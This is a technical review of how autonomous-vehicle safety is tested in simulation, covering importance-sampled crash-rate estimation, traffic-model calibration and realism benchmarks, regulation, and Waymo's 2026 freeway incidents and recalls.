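In the 2021 version, the researchers fixed the probability that the selected vehicle would act dangerously. A later version, described in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), uses a neural network to choose that probability from moment to moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the network with a reward of zero for runs that end without a crash and a negative reward for runs that end with one. The penalty grows with the weight of the crash, so the network learns to avoid heavily weighted crashes, which make the estimate jump, and to produce crashes with small weights, which let the estimate settle quickly.

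Ordinary training by reward fails here because, in most steps, nothing a background vehicle does can cause a crash within the next second or so. The few informative steps get lost among the rest. "Dense" learning discards the uninformative steps and joins the remaining ones, so the network connects a crash directly with the decisions that led to it.

The researchers showed the effect on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned a reward only if the vehicle under test crashed. The network learned nothing when it trained on all the data. After dense learning discarded 99.3% of the steps, it found ways to cause crashes, including two that a short scripted cut-in test would miss. In one, a car cut in and forced the vehicle under test to brake, and another car changed lanes into it 2.8 seconds later. In the other, three vehicles boxed it in.

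For the full method, Feng and colleagues again counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Road | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km per test | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
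| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

On the 400-metre road, the researchers checked the estimate by running 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The vehicle under test crashed about once in six million tests in ordinary traffic and once in 311 in trained traffic, but after weighting, the two rates agreed, as did the types and severity of the crashes. Rarity is a problem both at the roundabout and on the highways, and the method reduces the testing needed by about the same amount in each.

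The researchers also drove a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two empty test tracks. The software received the positions of simulated vehicles as if they were real. On the highway track, 156 tests were enough for an estimate, compared with a calculated 25 million in ordinary traffic. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the university's announcement, says the method can reduce test miles by 99.99%. Only the track tests reached that level, as the reductions for the highway simulations in the table were between 99.89% and 99.95%.

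An estimate from 156 tests may be precise for crashes that begin with another driver's dangerous move, because the trained traffic produces many of them, but it provides little information about crashes that the vehicle causes unprovoked. By the rule of three, 156 tests without an unprovoked crash would show only that such crashes happen in fewer than about 2% of tests. A fault that caused a crash in one test in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed, even though it would make the vehicle about 80 times as dangerous as the estimate implies.

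### Ranking danger within a scene

A crash rate summarises thousands of runs, but a developer may also want individual scenes of a chosen difficulty. Fixed thresholds work poorly because the same measurement can be normal in one scene and alarming in another. In *How corner is a corner case?* (October 2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison propose percentile control, which ranks how dangerous an outcome is against the others that could plausibly have followed in the same scene.

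The measure of danger here is the smallest post-encroachment time (PET) between the vehicle under test and any surrounding vehicle over about seven seconds. In the German highD recordings, the PET fell to one second or less in 32% of scenes with three to five vehicles, but in 61% of scenes with nine or more. A PET of one second therefore ranks around the 68th percentile of danger in sparse traffic and the 39th in dense traffic. Vehicles in dense traffic follow one another closely, so a short PET there is often ordinary driving.

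The system's first model uses just under a second of recorded movement to estimate how likely each PET is over the following seven seconds. If a tester asks for the 90th percentile, the target is the PET that only 10% of plausible futures would fall below. A second model then generates paths for all the vehicles, including the one under test. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in 50 steps. During the last 15 steps, the program measures the PET of the emerging scene and nudges the vehicles' paths to bring it closer to the target.

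The researchers requested five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for each of 96 recorded scenes, and repeated every request three times. Of the 1,440 requests, 1,422 (98.75%) came within five percentile points, and the average error in PET was about a hundredth of a second. They then switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Requests met |
|---|---|
| Full system | 98.75% |
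| Nudging only | 95.07% |
| Model told the percentile, no nudging | 24.79% |
| Neither | 16.18% |

Telling a model how dangerous a scene should be therefore has little effect unless something measures the scene and corrects it. Six other generators met 13 to 17% of the requests, no better than the version that did not use the requests. In the full system's scenes, no vehicles overlapped, but a vehicle crossed the edge of the road in about 6% of them.

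The percentile does not measure how often an event happens in real traffic. Both the target and the score come from the same estimated distribution, so a score of 98.75% shows only that the generator follows that distribution, even if the distribution is wrong. The distribution was estimated from fewer than 10,000 training clips of German highways in good weather.

The requested percentiles are also far less extreme than a crash. One plausible future in ten is at least as dangerous as the 90th percentile, so with seven-second clips, an ordinary driver would meet such a moment about once every 70 seconds. If drivers crash once in 479,000 highway miles, then at 65 mph roughly one clip in four million contains a crash, which puts a crash at about the 99.99997th percentile. A tolerance of five points is far too coarse to target that percentile, and 10,000 clips are too few to show what traffic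 looks like at that level of danger.

The percentile also describes a future in which the model controls the vehicle under test. Real driving software may brake earlier or change lanes, and the scene will then no longer have the requested rank. Percentile control is therefore most useful for building a set of starting situations that range from mild to difficult, in both sparse and dense traffic.

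A simpler method grades scenes against human braking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, calculated how hard a vehicle would have to brake in a range of cut-ins and compared this with how hard people brake in recorded cut-ins. A cut-in is high-risk if it requires harder braking than people used in 99% of the recordings. This scale doesn't measure crash frequency either, but a developer can easily see what a failure means.

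### A crash rate for city driving

The Michigan group has since applied its method to whole city trips. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source simulator that adds dangerous behaviour by cars, cyclists and pedestrians to ordinary traffic. Each behaviour has a trigger, such as a slower car within 20 metres, and a probability that researchers can adjust to match crash records. The simulator raises these probabilities during a test and weights the results as before.

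About 6,000 test runs of Autoware's planner, which took 936 hours of computing, gave an estimate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 240 miles. This was about 2,000 times the human-driver rate used for comparison. The planner received the true positions of everything around it, so mistakes in reading sensor data did not contribute to the crashes.

Continuous traffic can reveal failures that a single staged event would miss. In one crash, a car cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a complete stop. After the car had driven off, Autoware started moving again very slowly, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Autoware would have passed a test that ended as soon as the cut-in was over.

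In Part II of their 2026 study, Liu, Wang and colleagues report a newer estimate for Autoware of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The ratio has halved since 2025, mainly because the human rate used for comparison rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. Autoware's estimated rate also fell, by 28%.

Per mile, Autoware crashed about 2,100 times as often in the city as the IDM vehicle did in the 2021 highway test, and about 6,400 times as often as the trained vehicle. The two tests used different software and different simulators, so these figures do not show that cities are harder than highways. Importance sampling becomes necessary as a vehicle approaches human safety, but software that crashes as often as Autoware can be tested without it. At one crash every 240 miles, ordinary simulated traffic would produce 30 crashes in about 7,200 miles, which takes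 little computing time.

### What if the assumed traffic is wrong?

The most serious objection to all these estimates is that the numerator of the weight, the probability of an action in real traffic, may be wrong. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the tester assumes, the estimated crash rate from them will be half what it should be, however many runs the tester adds. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their method gives the same result on average as their simulated ordinary traffic. This does not show that the simulated traffic resembles a real highway.

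Some of the simulation's assumptions are clearly unrealistic. No background vehicle can brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, although a real car can manage about 7. Suppose the vehicle under test is travelling at 30 metres per second, reacts in one second and then brakes at 7. To avoid a crash, it needs a gap of five metres if the car ahead brakes at 4, but 30 metres if that car brakes at 7. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the danger of following too closely. Every simulated lane change also takes one second, which makes cut-ins more abrupt than most real ones. The two errors push the crash rate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

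The simulated drivers also decide at each step without any memory of the last one. Suppose drivers fail to react in 1% of one-second steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that a driver fails to react for three seconds in a row is one in a million. But a driver who misses one second because they are reading a message is likely to miss the next. If the chance of missing each following second is 50%, the chance of a three-second lapse is one in 400. A tester who checked only how often drivers react in a single second could not distinguish the two cases.

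Rare actions are the hardest to estimate, and they matter most. An action that never appears in the recordings gets a probability of zero, so it never happens in the test. Yet by the rule of three, an action missing from 14,000 lane changes could still occur as often as once in 4,700. The 2021 study may have had this problem. In 2,000 kilometres of its ordinary simulated traffic, no vehicle cut in less than 1.5 seconds ahead of the vehicle under test, while Krajewski and colleagues found a cut-in about every 53 kilometres in their German recordings. They defined cut-ins differently, but the simulated drivers may still have been much less aggressive than real ones.

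Testers can adjust the simulated traffic until its overall crash rate matches the real one. In the city simulation, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types is similar too. This is a useful check, but a weaker one if the researchers also used crash data to set the probabilities. It also covers only crashes between human drivers. An automated vehicle that brakes more often or merges more slowly will meet different situations, and matching the human crash rate does not show that the simulated drivers respond to those correctly. Hickert and colleagues found a further weakness in highway models, which researchers often tune partly by hand, rarely documenting how.

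Simulation is more reliable for comparing two versions of the driving software than for estimating the crash rate of either one. If both versions run in the same simulated traffic, and dangerous cut-ins are twice as common in reality as in the simulation, both crash rates will be too low by half, but the better version will still rank higher as long as the two crash in the same kinds of situation. If one mostly crashes in cut-ins and the other mostly in merges, an error in the frequency of either event can reverse the result.

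Weighting can't account for events that nobody put into the simulator. For example, a program that chooses between lane changes and accelerations will never close a road. Yet a rider quoted in Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* said that a Waymo robotaxi drove onto a closed road. Testers can add road closures once someone has thought of them, but they would then have to guess how often vehicles encounter closures and what form the closures take.

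Crash records contain some events that a modeller would not have imagined. Waymo reconstructed and simulated fatal collisions that had happened in the conditions in which its vehicles operate (Scanlon, 2021). It did so because even human drivers would have had few severe crashes over the distance its vehicles had covered. Such a study can show whether the software would have avoided crashes that people had, but not which crashes only an automated vehicle would have. It also gives no crash rate, because every simulated scene begins shortly before a recorded crash.

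## How can simulated highway traffic be checked against real traffic?

Testers can compare a simulation with real traffic at three levels: the paths of individual vehicles, the spread of behaviour across many drivers, and patterns along a whole road, such as travel times and stop-and-go waves. A simulator may do well at one level and badly at another, so testers can't interpret a good score without knowing which level it measures.

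### Paths, distributions and whole roads

Displacement error checks individual paths. Its main weakness is that a recording shows only one of the things a driver might reasonably have done. Suppose a driver stuck behind a truck at 25 metres per second pulls out and passes at 30, and a simulated driver waits eight seconds before doing the same. By then the two cars are 40 metres apart, although both drivers behaved realistically. A common remedy is to run the scene many times and count only the run closest to the recording.

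Scoring each car by its own best simulated run can hide bad interactions. Suppose a real ramp car merged ahead of a highway car, which slowed to let it in. In one simulated run neither car slows and they collide, and in another both slow to let the other go first. Both cars still get a perfect score, because the ramp car was right in the first run and the highway car in the second. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes a joint displacement error, which scores all the vehicles together on the same run and so would show that one car was wrong each time.

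A tester can also compare the real and simulated distributions of gaps between cars, speeds, lane changes and near misses. For example, half the drivers in a real lane might leave a one-second gap at 30 metres per second and the other half two seconds, while every simulated driver leaves 1.5 seconds. With five-metre cars, both lanes carry 2,160 vehicles per hour, so counting vehicles would not reveal the difference. But if every driver takes 1.2 seconds to react to an emergency stop and all the cars brake equally well, half the real drivers would hit the car ahead and none of the simulated ones would.

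To check traffic across the whole road, testers compare simulated flow, travel times and traffic waves with real ones. There is plenty of highway data for this. California's sensor network alone has nearly 40,000 detection points that record speeds and volumes every 30 seconds, according to Hickert and colleagues.

Averages can also mislead by hiding stop-and-go traffic. A driver at a steady 10 metres per second covers six kilometres in ten minutes, and so does one who spends half the time at 20 metres per second and half at a standstill. But only the second driver repeatedly reaches the back of a queue. A time-space diagram, which plots each vehicle's position against time, shows a stop-and-go wave as a band moving upstream. Richardson and colleagues propose comparing the full simulated and real diagrams as the main test of simulated highway traffic, but so far they have judged the match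 only by eye.

### The calibration illusion

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's settings until its output matches measurements from a real road. Doing this by hand is slow. Hickert and colleagues cite a study in which collecting the data, building a model of one freeway and calibrating it typically took between 180 and 4,500 working hours. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for good settings automatically.

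In *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (August 2026), Hickert and colleagues argue that the automation of calibration is largely an illusion. People still choose which settings the program may change, over what ranges and from what starting point, and they rarely report these choices. Researchers also seldom test new methods against old ones. Of the papers on recent methods in the review, only one compared its method with more than one predecessor.

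To compare calibration methods fairly, the researchers built AutoTune, a benchmark in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO. It has three road networks: a 1.3-kilometre road with an on-ramp, three miles of Interstate 24 in one direction, and both directions of the four-mile stretch covered by I-24 MOTION's cameras. A calibration method can adjust how many vehicles enter and where they leave, how they follow one another and change lanes, how much drivers differ, and technical settings such as the time step. The published code includes every choice that would otherwise stay hidden.

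The August version gives figures only for the smallest network, where 400 vehicles pass in eight minutes. The "real" traffic there is itself a simulation, so a perfect match is possible in principle. Lower numbers are better:

| Calibration method | Error in vehicle counts | Error in headways | Error in speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default settings | 5.06 | 30.7 | 39.8% |
| IDM fitted to individual vehicles | 5.93 | 27.8 | 32.9% |
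| Genetic algorithm | 4.40 | 23.4 | 9.6% |
| SPSA (repeated small random changes) | 3.59 | 23.5 | 18.1% |
| Simulation-in-the-loop search | 3.71 | 18.1 | 5.2% |

SPSA, which the researchers had tuned to vehicle counts alone, matched those counts best. However, its lead was well within the variation between runs, and its speed error was more than three times that of the simulation-in-the-loop search. The IDM fitted to individual vehicles did worse on counts than the default settings. This may be weak evidence about the IDM itself, because the methods that adjusted more kinds of settings generally did better.

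On the larger roads, the evidence consists of maps of speed over time and distance. The genetic algorithm reproduced a day of steady congestion reasonably well but failed on a day with stop-and-go waves. On the full four miles, the waves disappeared from the simulation. A simulator whose headway distribution is 20% off may still be useful, but one without waves cannot test how a vehicle responds to them.

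Small technical choices also had large effects. A 10% change in a setting that calibration usually ignores could more than double the speed error, and a 10% change in the time step visibly altered the waves. Adding 5% random noise to the sensor data spoiled the match even on the smallest network. Two teams using nominally the same method could therefore get very different traffic.

Errors can also cancel each other out. If too few vehicles enter the simulated road, unrealistic car-following may still produce the right amount of congestion. The simulator then passes a check against today's traffic, but it may fail when an automated vehicle that drives differently from people joins the road. Checking the simulator against a day not used for calibration would expose some of these errors, and checking individual headways would expose others.

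### Calibrating vehicles and flow together

Since a match at one level does not guarantee a match at another, a natural idea is to calibrate for both. Hu and colleagues published a method for this in December 2025. It works in three steps:

1. **Match the flow.** The program adjusts how many vehicles enter from each road until the traffic density and the average speed of the automated vehicle are close to the real values.
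2. **Find the settings that matter.** Twenty settings control how vehicles behave. With four values each, they allow about a trillion combinations. The program tries 64, chosen so that each setting's effect shows up separately, and keeps the ten settings with the largest effects.
3. **Tune those settings.** A genetic algorithm tries 20 combinations at a time, mixes and alters the best ones, and repeats this for up to 15 rounds. It aims to match headways, the gaps in which vehicles change lanes, and the number of cut-ins.

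The method reduced the total vehicle-level error by 83.53% compared with an existing method that calibrates only the flow, according to the paper's abstract and results section, although the conclusion gives 96.88%. It also took 76.75% less time. The remaining errors ranged from 9.0% to 27.4%, depending on the measure.

Almost all the improvement came from lane changes and cut-ins. Headways did not improve significantly, perhaps because drivers in the same traffic follow one another similarly, while lane changes depend more on what each driver wants.

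However, traffic volume and speed matched real traffic slightly less well than under the flow-only method, because the last step disturbs the match achieved by the first. For example, if the program raises the headway from 1.5 to 1.8 seconds at 60 km/h, a full lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,710 vehicles per hour instead of 2,000. Repeating the steps in turn might reduce this conflict but would take longer.

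These figures are weak evidence about fast highways. The data come from one half-hour drive on 10 kilometres of expressway in Changchun, China, and the simulated automated vehicle had a target speed of only 60 km/h. Four of the five vehicle-level measures in the final score were also tuning targets, which gave the method an advantage over a rival method that was not tuned to them. A difference of a single cut-in also counts as a 100% error, so the total score is sensitive to chance.

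### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

Developers of learned traffic models often test them in a public contest run by Waymo. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realistic traffic as traffic that matches the full range of human behaviour. The contest does not rely on simpler measures because displacement error penalises reasonable alternatives to the recorded path, and a model can achieve a low collision rate by keeping vehicles still.

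A contestant's model receives about one second of recorded movement and a map. It must then produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians in each. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the contest's web page, lists what the scoring program compares with the recording:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, and how fast each road user turns.
- **Interaction:** collisions, the distance to the nearest object, and time to collision.
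- **Position on the road:** leaving the road, the distance to its edge, and running red lights.

For each of these features, the program estimates how likely the recorded value is in the simulated traffic. Suppose a real car slowed from 30 to 26 metres per second. If eight of the 32 simulated versions of that car are travelling at about 26 at that moment, the estimated probability is 0.25. If all 32 are still travelling at 30, the estimate is close to zero. A model therefore scores better by producing a variety of plausible outcomes instead of a single best guess.

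The program averages the logarithms of these probabilities over time, so a single moment with a probability near zero lowers the result sharply. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.5 when averaged this way, but 0.9 and 0.01 give less than 0.1. The final score is a weighted mean of the scores for all the features.

A combined realism score can hide important differences. TerraZero, for example, scored slightly below a leading imitation model on overall realism, although its vehicles collided far less often. For safety testing, the separate scores for collisions and time to collision are more informative than the total.

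The contest also may not show how well a model simulates highway traffic. Hickert and colleagues describe the setting of its recordings as "urban, varied", and Waymo's description of the contest includes no separate score for highways. If most scenes come from city streets, a model could drive badly at 30 metres per second and still rank near the top. The contest also leaves out road users who appear after the simulation starts, which on a highway may include a fast car that was hidden behind a truck.

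A tester who wants to use this score for highways should therefore recalculate it on highway recordings and check its speed categories. If the highest category covered everything above 25 metres per second, for example, a truck at 26 and a car at 38 would be scored as having the same speed.

### Does realistic traffic react realistically?

In the contest, the same model controls the automated vehicle and all the traffic around it, so it can avoid a collision by moving either vehicle. In a real test, it can move only the background traffic. ReactSim-Bench, a study by Zhang and colleagues, tested six learned models under both conditions. In the realism test, each model controlled every vehicle. In the reaction test, it controlled only the background traffic, while the automated vehicle followed a path chosen to cause a conflict.

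| Model | ADE in the realism test | Collisions per scene, realism test | Collisions per scene, reaction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |

The table counts background vehicles that were at fault in a collision with the automated vehicle. For the three models closest to the recordings, these collisions rose by a factor of 11 to 15 between the tests. Part of that increase must come from the reaction test's harder scenes.

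Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic models do not necessarily react better. MTR is the clearest example. It deviated most from the recordings but had less than a quarter as many collisions as CTG in the reaction test. They also note that CATK was more realistic than SMART but reacted slightly worse, though the difference is about two collisions in 2,636 scenes, too few to mean much.

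The three models with the lowest average displacement error also had the fewest collisions in the reaction test. Testers may therefore be able to use a realism score to discard weak models, but a good score does not prove that a model will respond properly to unfamiliar driving.

Tuning a model for realism can make its reactions worse. In the reaction test, most models did better when they updated their plans more than once a second, because they could respond sooner to what the automated vehicle was doing. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which realism scores improved when models updated less than once every two seconds, since each update adds a small error. The study has no separate results for highways, where a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres during a two-second delay.

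### Is the most realistic traffic the best for training?

Developers also train driving software in simulated traffic, and the most human-like simulated drivers may not be the most useful for training. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (October 2026) tested this on a simulated highway and in a task where a person hands an object to a robot.

For the highway, the researchers built eight driver models. Three combined the lane-changing model MOBIL with a car-following formula, three were neural networks trained on the German highD recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. The researchers trained driving software in traffic made up of each model, then tested it against versions of all eight fitted to separate recordings. They ranked the models for use in training by the software's average reward, which favoured fast and safe driving. They then checked whether common measures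 of realism would have ranked the same model first.

No measure reliably led to a good training partner in both tasks. In the highway task, choosing the model with the most realistic headways gave the best training partner or one nearly as good, as did choosing by an average over speed, acceleration, headway and relative speed. In the handover task, choosing by an average over similar physical features gave the worst partner.

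The Fréchet distance, which Qiu and colleagues used to compare PHASE with the IDM, was especially unstable. The model that scored best on it ranged from the best highway training model to one near the bottom, depending on how a program had condensed each path into a list of numbers. PHASE's lead over the IDM might therefore change if the paths were condensed differently.

The study also shows that simulated traffic can pass a distribution check and still be unrealistic. Of the eight models, one neural network had the closest average match to real speeds, accelerations and headways, but its vehicles crashed in 63% of runs and left the road in 75%. The IDM's vehicles matched the recordings less closely but crashed in only 0.06% of runs.

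The same crash-prone network was among the best models for training driving software. The researchers suggest that training against difficult but structured behaviour makes the software robust, while training against purely random driving helps little. Their test may exaggerate this benefit because it included no real drivers, and five of its eight models belong to types that crashed in about 45% to 98% of runs. Software trained with erratic simulated drivers would be expected to do well against more of them.

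A traffic model that works for training may still be useless for measuring safety. If its background vehicles crash on their own in most runs, a tester cannot tell how often the vehicle under test would crash on a real road.

### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Regulators now must decide when a simulated result counts as evidence. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They may use virtual tests as part of that evidence if they have validated the test environment. They must also monitor the vehicles in service, which can reveal events that the simulation missed.

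According to UN News (2026), virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". Simulation alone cannot show that a vehicle is safe, however. A companion proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines virtual tests with tests on a track and on real roads. A developer can use the physical tests to check the simulator directly, for example by staging the same cut-in on a track and in simulation and comparing how the vehicle responds. This checks the simulated vehicle but not the simulated drivers, because the tester decides what the other drivers do on a track.

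Draft guidance to the rules covers how to assess a simulation's credibility, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that its drafters planned to refine it for a September 2026 meeting. The guidance also covers a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive. For a truck that drives itself only on highways, relevant evidence would include realistic headways, merges and queues at highway speeds, and a good score on city scenes would not be enough.

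The new regulation, No. 185, does not appear to be divided by road type. GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summary of its scope lists vehicle categories, including cars, buses and heavy trucks. The older UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, is much closer to a highway rule.

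## In what ways is city traffic the harder case?

UN Regulation 157 covers only roads with separated directions and no pedestrians or cyclists, which leaves out much of what makes city traffic hard to simulate. A city simulator needs to model people as well as vehicles, paths that cross as well as merge, and road users who stay hidden until the last moment. Waymo (2021), in a post about San Francisco, also describes narrow streets, unusual road geometry and layouts that keep changing. Passengers there may hop out of double-parked cars, and scooters may cut across traffic against a red light.

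### More kinds of conflict

At a crossroads with one lane in each direction, drivers can arrive from four sides and turn left, turn right or go straight, which makes 12 possible movements. The table shows the number of places where these movements conflict when traffic drives on the right, compared with the number at a single-lane highway ramp.

| Conflict | Highway on-ramp | Highway exit | Crossroads |
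|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicle paths join | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Two vehicle paths separate | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Two vehicle paths cross | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| A vehicle path passes over a pedestrian crossing | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Traffic signals keep many of these movements apart, but seldom all of them. Many signals let drivers turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic, or turn right while people are crossing the side street. A driver turning left needs a gap in the oncoming cars and a gap between the pedestrians on the far side at the same time. A simulator could reproduce the cars and the pedestrians well separately and still make these gaps coincide too often or too rarely.

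These counts make highway merging look simpler than it is, because drivers can merge anywhere along a ramp lane and may negotiate for several seconds. But merging vehicles all travel in roughly the same direction, while vehicles at a crossroads also meet head-on and side-on. In those encounters, time to collision (TTC) often fails as a measure of danger.

### People on foot

Measured by the area each could reach in two seconds, a pedestrian is easier to predict than a fast car. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, accelerate at up to 2 and swerve at up to 3 could end up anywhere in an area about 18 metres long and 12 metres wide. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second can get no further than 3 metres away.

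Drivers, however, use little of the area open to them because they mostly follow lanes. Pedestrians can stop or turn round within a single step. Within the 3 metres, someone standing at the kerb could either stay put or walk into the path of a car, and their movement so far may not show which they will do.

Pedestrians may also be hidden until a car is too close to stop. Suppose someone steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of a car and freezes in its path. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second hits the pedestrian at 5.5 metres per second. At 9 metres per second, it stops about 20 centimetres short.

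When a parked van could be hiding a pedestrian, the safer driver slows down before anyone is visible. To test for that habit, a simulator has to put people behind vans about as often as in reality. If nobody ever steps out, software that never slows down scores best because it makes the most progress. Software that crawls past all parked vehicles will score best if somebody steps out from behind every tenth van. Trucks can also hide a stationary car on a highway, but a city street may have a parked vehicle that could hide someone every few metres.

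City simulators also need a longer list of behaviours. The University of Michigan's 2021 highway test needed only 33 actions for its background drivers. For a city simulator such as the group's later TeraSim, researchers also have to think of each dangerous thing a cyclist or pedestrian might do and find data on how often it happens.

### Junctions, signals and routes

A wrong guess about where a driver is going causes a larger error in the car's predicted position at a junction than on a highway. If two cars leave the middle of a crossroads at 7 metres per second, one going straight on and the other turning left, they are roughly 30 metres apart three seconds later. A car that changes lanes on a highway is only about 3.5 metres to the side of where it would otherwise have been.

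A car also has more possible routes in a city than on a highway. At 10 metres per second, a city car covers 300 metres in a 30-second scene and may pass two crossroads. It can go left, right or straight on at each, which gives it nine possible routes. A highway car covers 900 metres in that time but usually passes no more than one exit, so it has two routes at most.

Traffic lights add decisions with no single correct answer. For example, a driver travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) might be 40 metres from the stop line when the light turns amber for three seconds. A driver who continues at that speed covers 42 metres and just crosses the line before the light turns red. A driver who stops has to brake at 3.8 metres per second squared after a one-second reaction time, which is firm but manageable. Either choice is reasonable, and the driver behind has to be ready for both. If a simulator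 gives every driver the same rule for amber lights, the vehicle under test never has to deal with this uncertainty.

Simulated drivers can exploit mistakes in how a modeller represents a junction. In the Tartu experiment by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, some vehicles learned to bypass the stop line by driving through the oncoming lane. A city map has many more stop lines, turning lanes and priority rules to get wrong than a highway map of the same length.

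### Why researchers often start with highways

Some researchers choose highways as the easier testbed because they have standardised geometry, simple routes and plentiful sensor data. On a highway, a vehicle's lane and its distance along the road give a traffic model most of the position information it needs. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing reproduced the main patterns of highway congestion with identical drivers in a single lane. A crossroads can't be simplified in a comparable way, because the interesting behaviour comes from drivers going in different directions.

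Highway sensor data also makes it easier to work out where vehicles go. If 2,000 vehicles per hour pass one sensor, 2,300 pass the next, and only an on-ramp lies between them, about 300 per hour must have entered from the ramp. On a city street, side roads, driveways and car parks may all lie between two sensors, and the same difference could come from any of them.

Highway data is also plentiful, with California's sensors alone producing around 115 million readings a day. But the calibration methods that Hickert and colleagues tried on Interstate 24 failed to reproduce the highway's stop-and-go waves. Plentiful data and simple geometry make a highway model easier to build and check, but do not guarantee that it will behave correctly.

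### How much of the difficulty is neglect?

Some highway problems may be hard only because fewer people have worked on them. The recordings in nuScenes and nuPlan come from cities, and Waymo's contest for traffic models has no separate highway score. All three comparisons of replayed and reactive traffic described earlier used city driving or city-centred services. Researchers who develop a method on such data are unlikely to notice if it fails at a highway speed of 30 metres per second.

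Neglect explains some highway problems much better than others:

| Problem on highways | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drivers see only 50 metres | Neglect | A designer can extend the range, at some cost in computing |
| Steering choices are too coarse | Neglect | Smaller angles solve most of the problem |
| Good benchmark scores may hide poor highway driving | Neglect | Researchers can score highway recordings separately |
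| Vehicles need long distances to stop | The road | Braking distance grows with the square of speed |
| Small errors grow into traffic waves | The road | No signal interrupts the chain of drivers |
| Drivers negotiate in dense merges | Both | The negotiation is difficult, and the most-used recordings contain few merges |

On the same German ramps, PHASE's success rate was 70 percentage points higher than that of the self-play method designed for cities. This gap gives a rough idea of how much the choice of method matters, but it probably exaggerates the effect of neglecting highways, since the training scenes suited PHASE.

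After researchers adapt a method to the type of road it simulates, the remaining errors look similar. In PHASE, 0.7% of vehicles collided with another vehicle in ten seconds of highway driving, while 0.44% of the vehicles in Cornelisse and colleagues' city scenes collided in nine seconds. The highway rate is about 1.4 times the city rate per second, but it is probably lower per kilometre, because the highway vehicles cover at least twice the distance in the same time. The scenes and the definitions of a collision differ, so neither comparison shows which type of road is harder to simulate, but they give no sign of a large difficulty unique to highways.

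Neglect can't fully explain why highway simulation is hard, though. Traffic engineers have studied highways for decades (NGSIM dates from 2005 and 2006, and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is older), yet stop-and-go waves and dense merges remain difficult. Researchers have neglected highways mostly in newer work on learned traffic models and the benchmarks used to rank them.

### Waymo's first year on freeways

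Waymo began taking public riders on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, and later added Miami and Austin. Its announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, cites millions of freeway miles, including trips with employees and guests. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, the company had also used closed courses and simulated roads to collect examples of traffic manoeuvres, system failures, crashes, and transitions between freeways and surface streets.

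Freeways are important to a taxi service. Lee recounts a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla using Interstate 10 finished a 21-mile trip in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo on surface streets needed nearly 55. Lee also noted that Waymo's cars would almost always obey the speed limit, so they might travel much more slowly than surrounding traffic. A highway traffic simulator can examine that kind of interaction, but the failures that followed were different.

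In April and May 2026, several Waymo cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered lanes closed for construction (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in May. In June it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). The recall report described more than a dozen of these incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated its software and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

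The closed-lane incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for a later recall list eight of them between 1 October and 6 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. These three may be among the eight.

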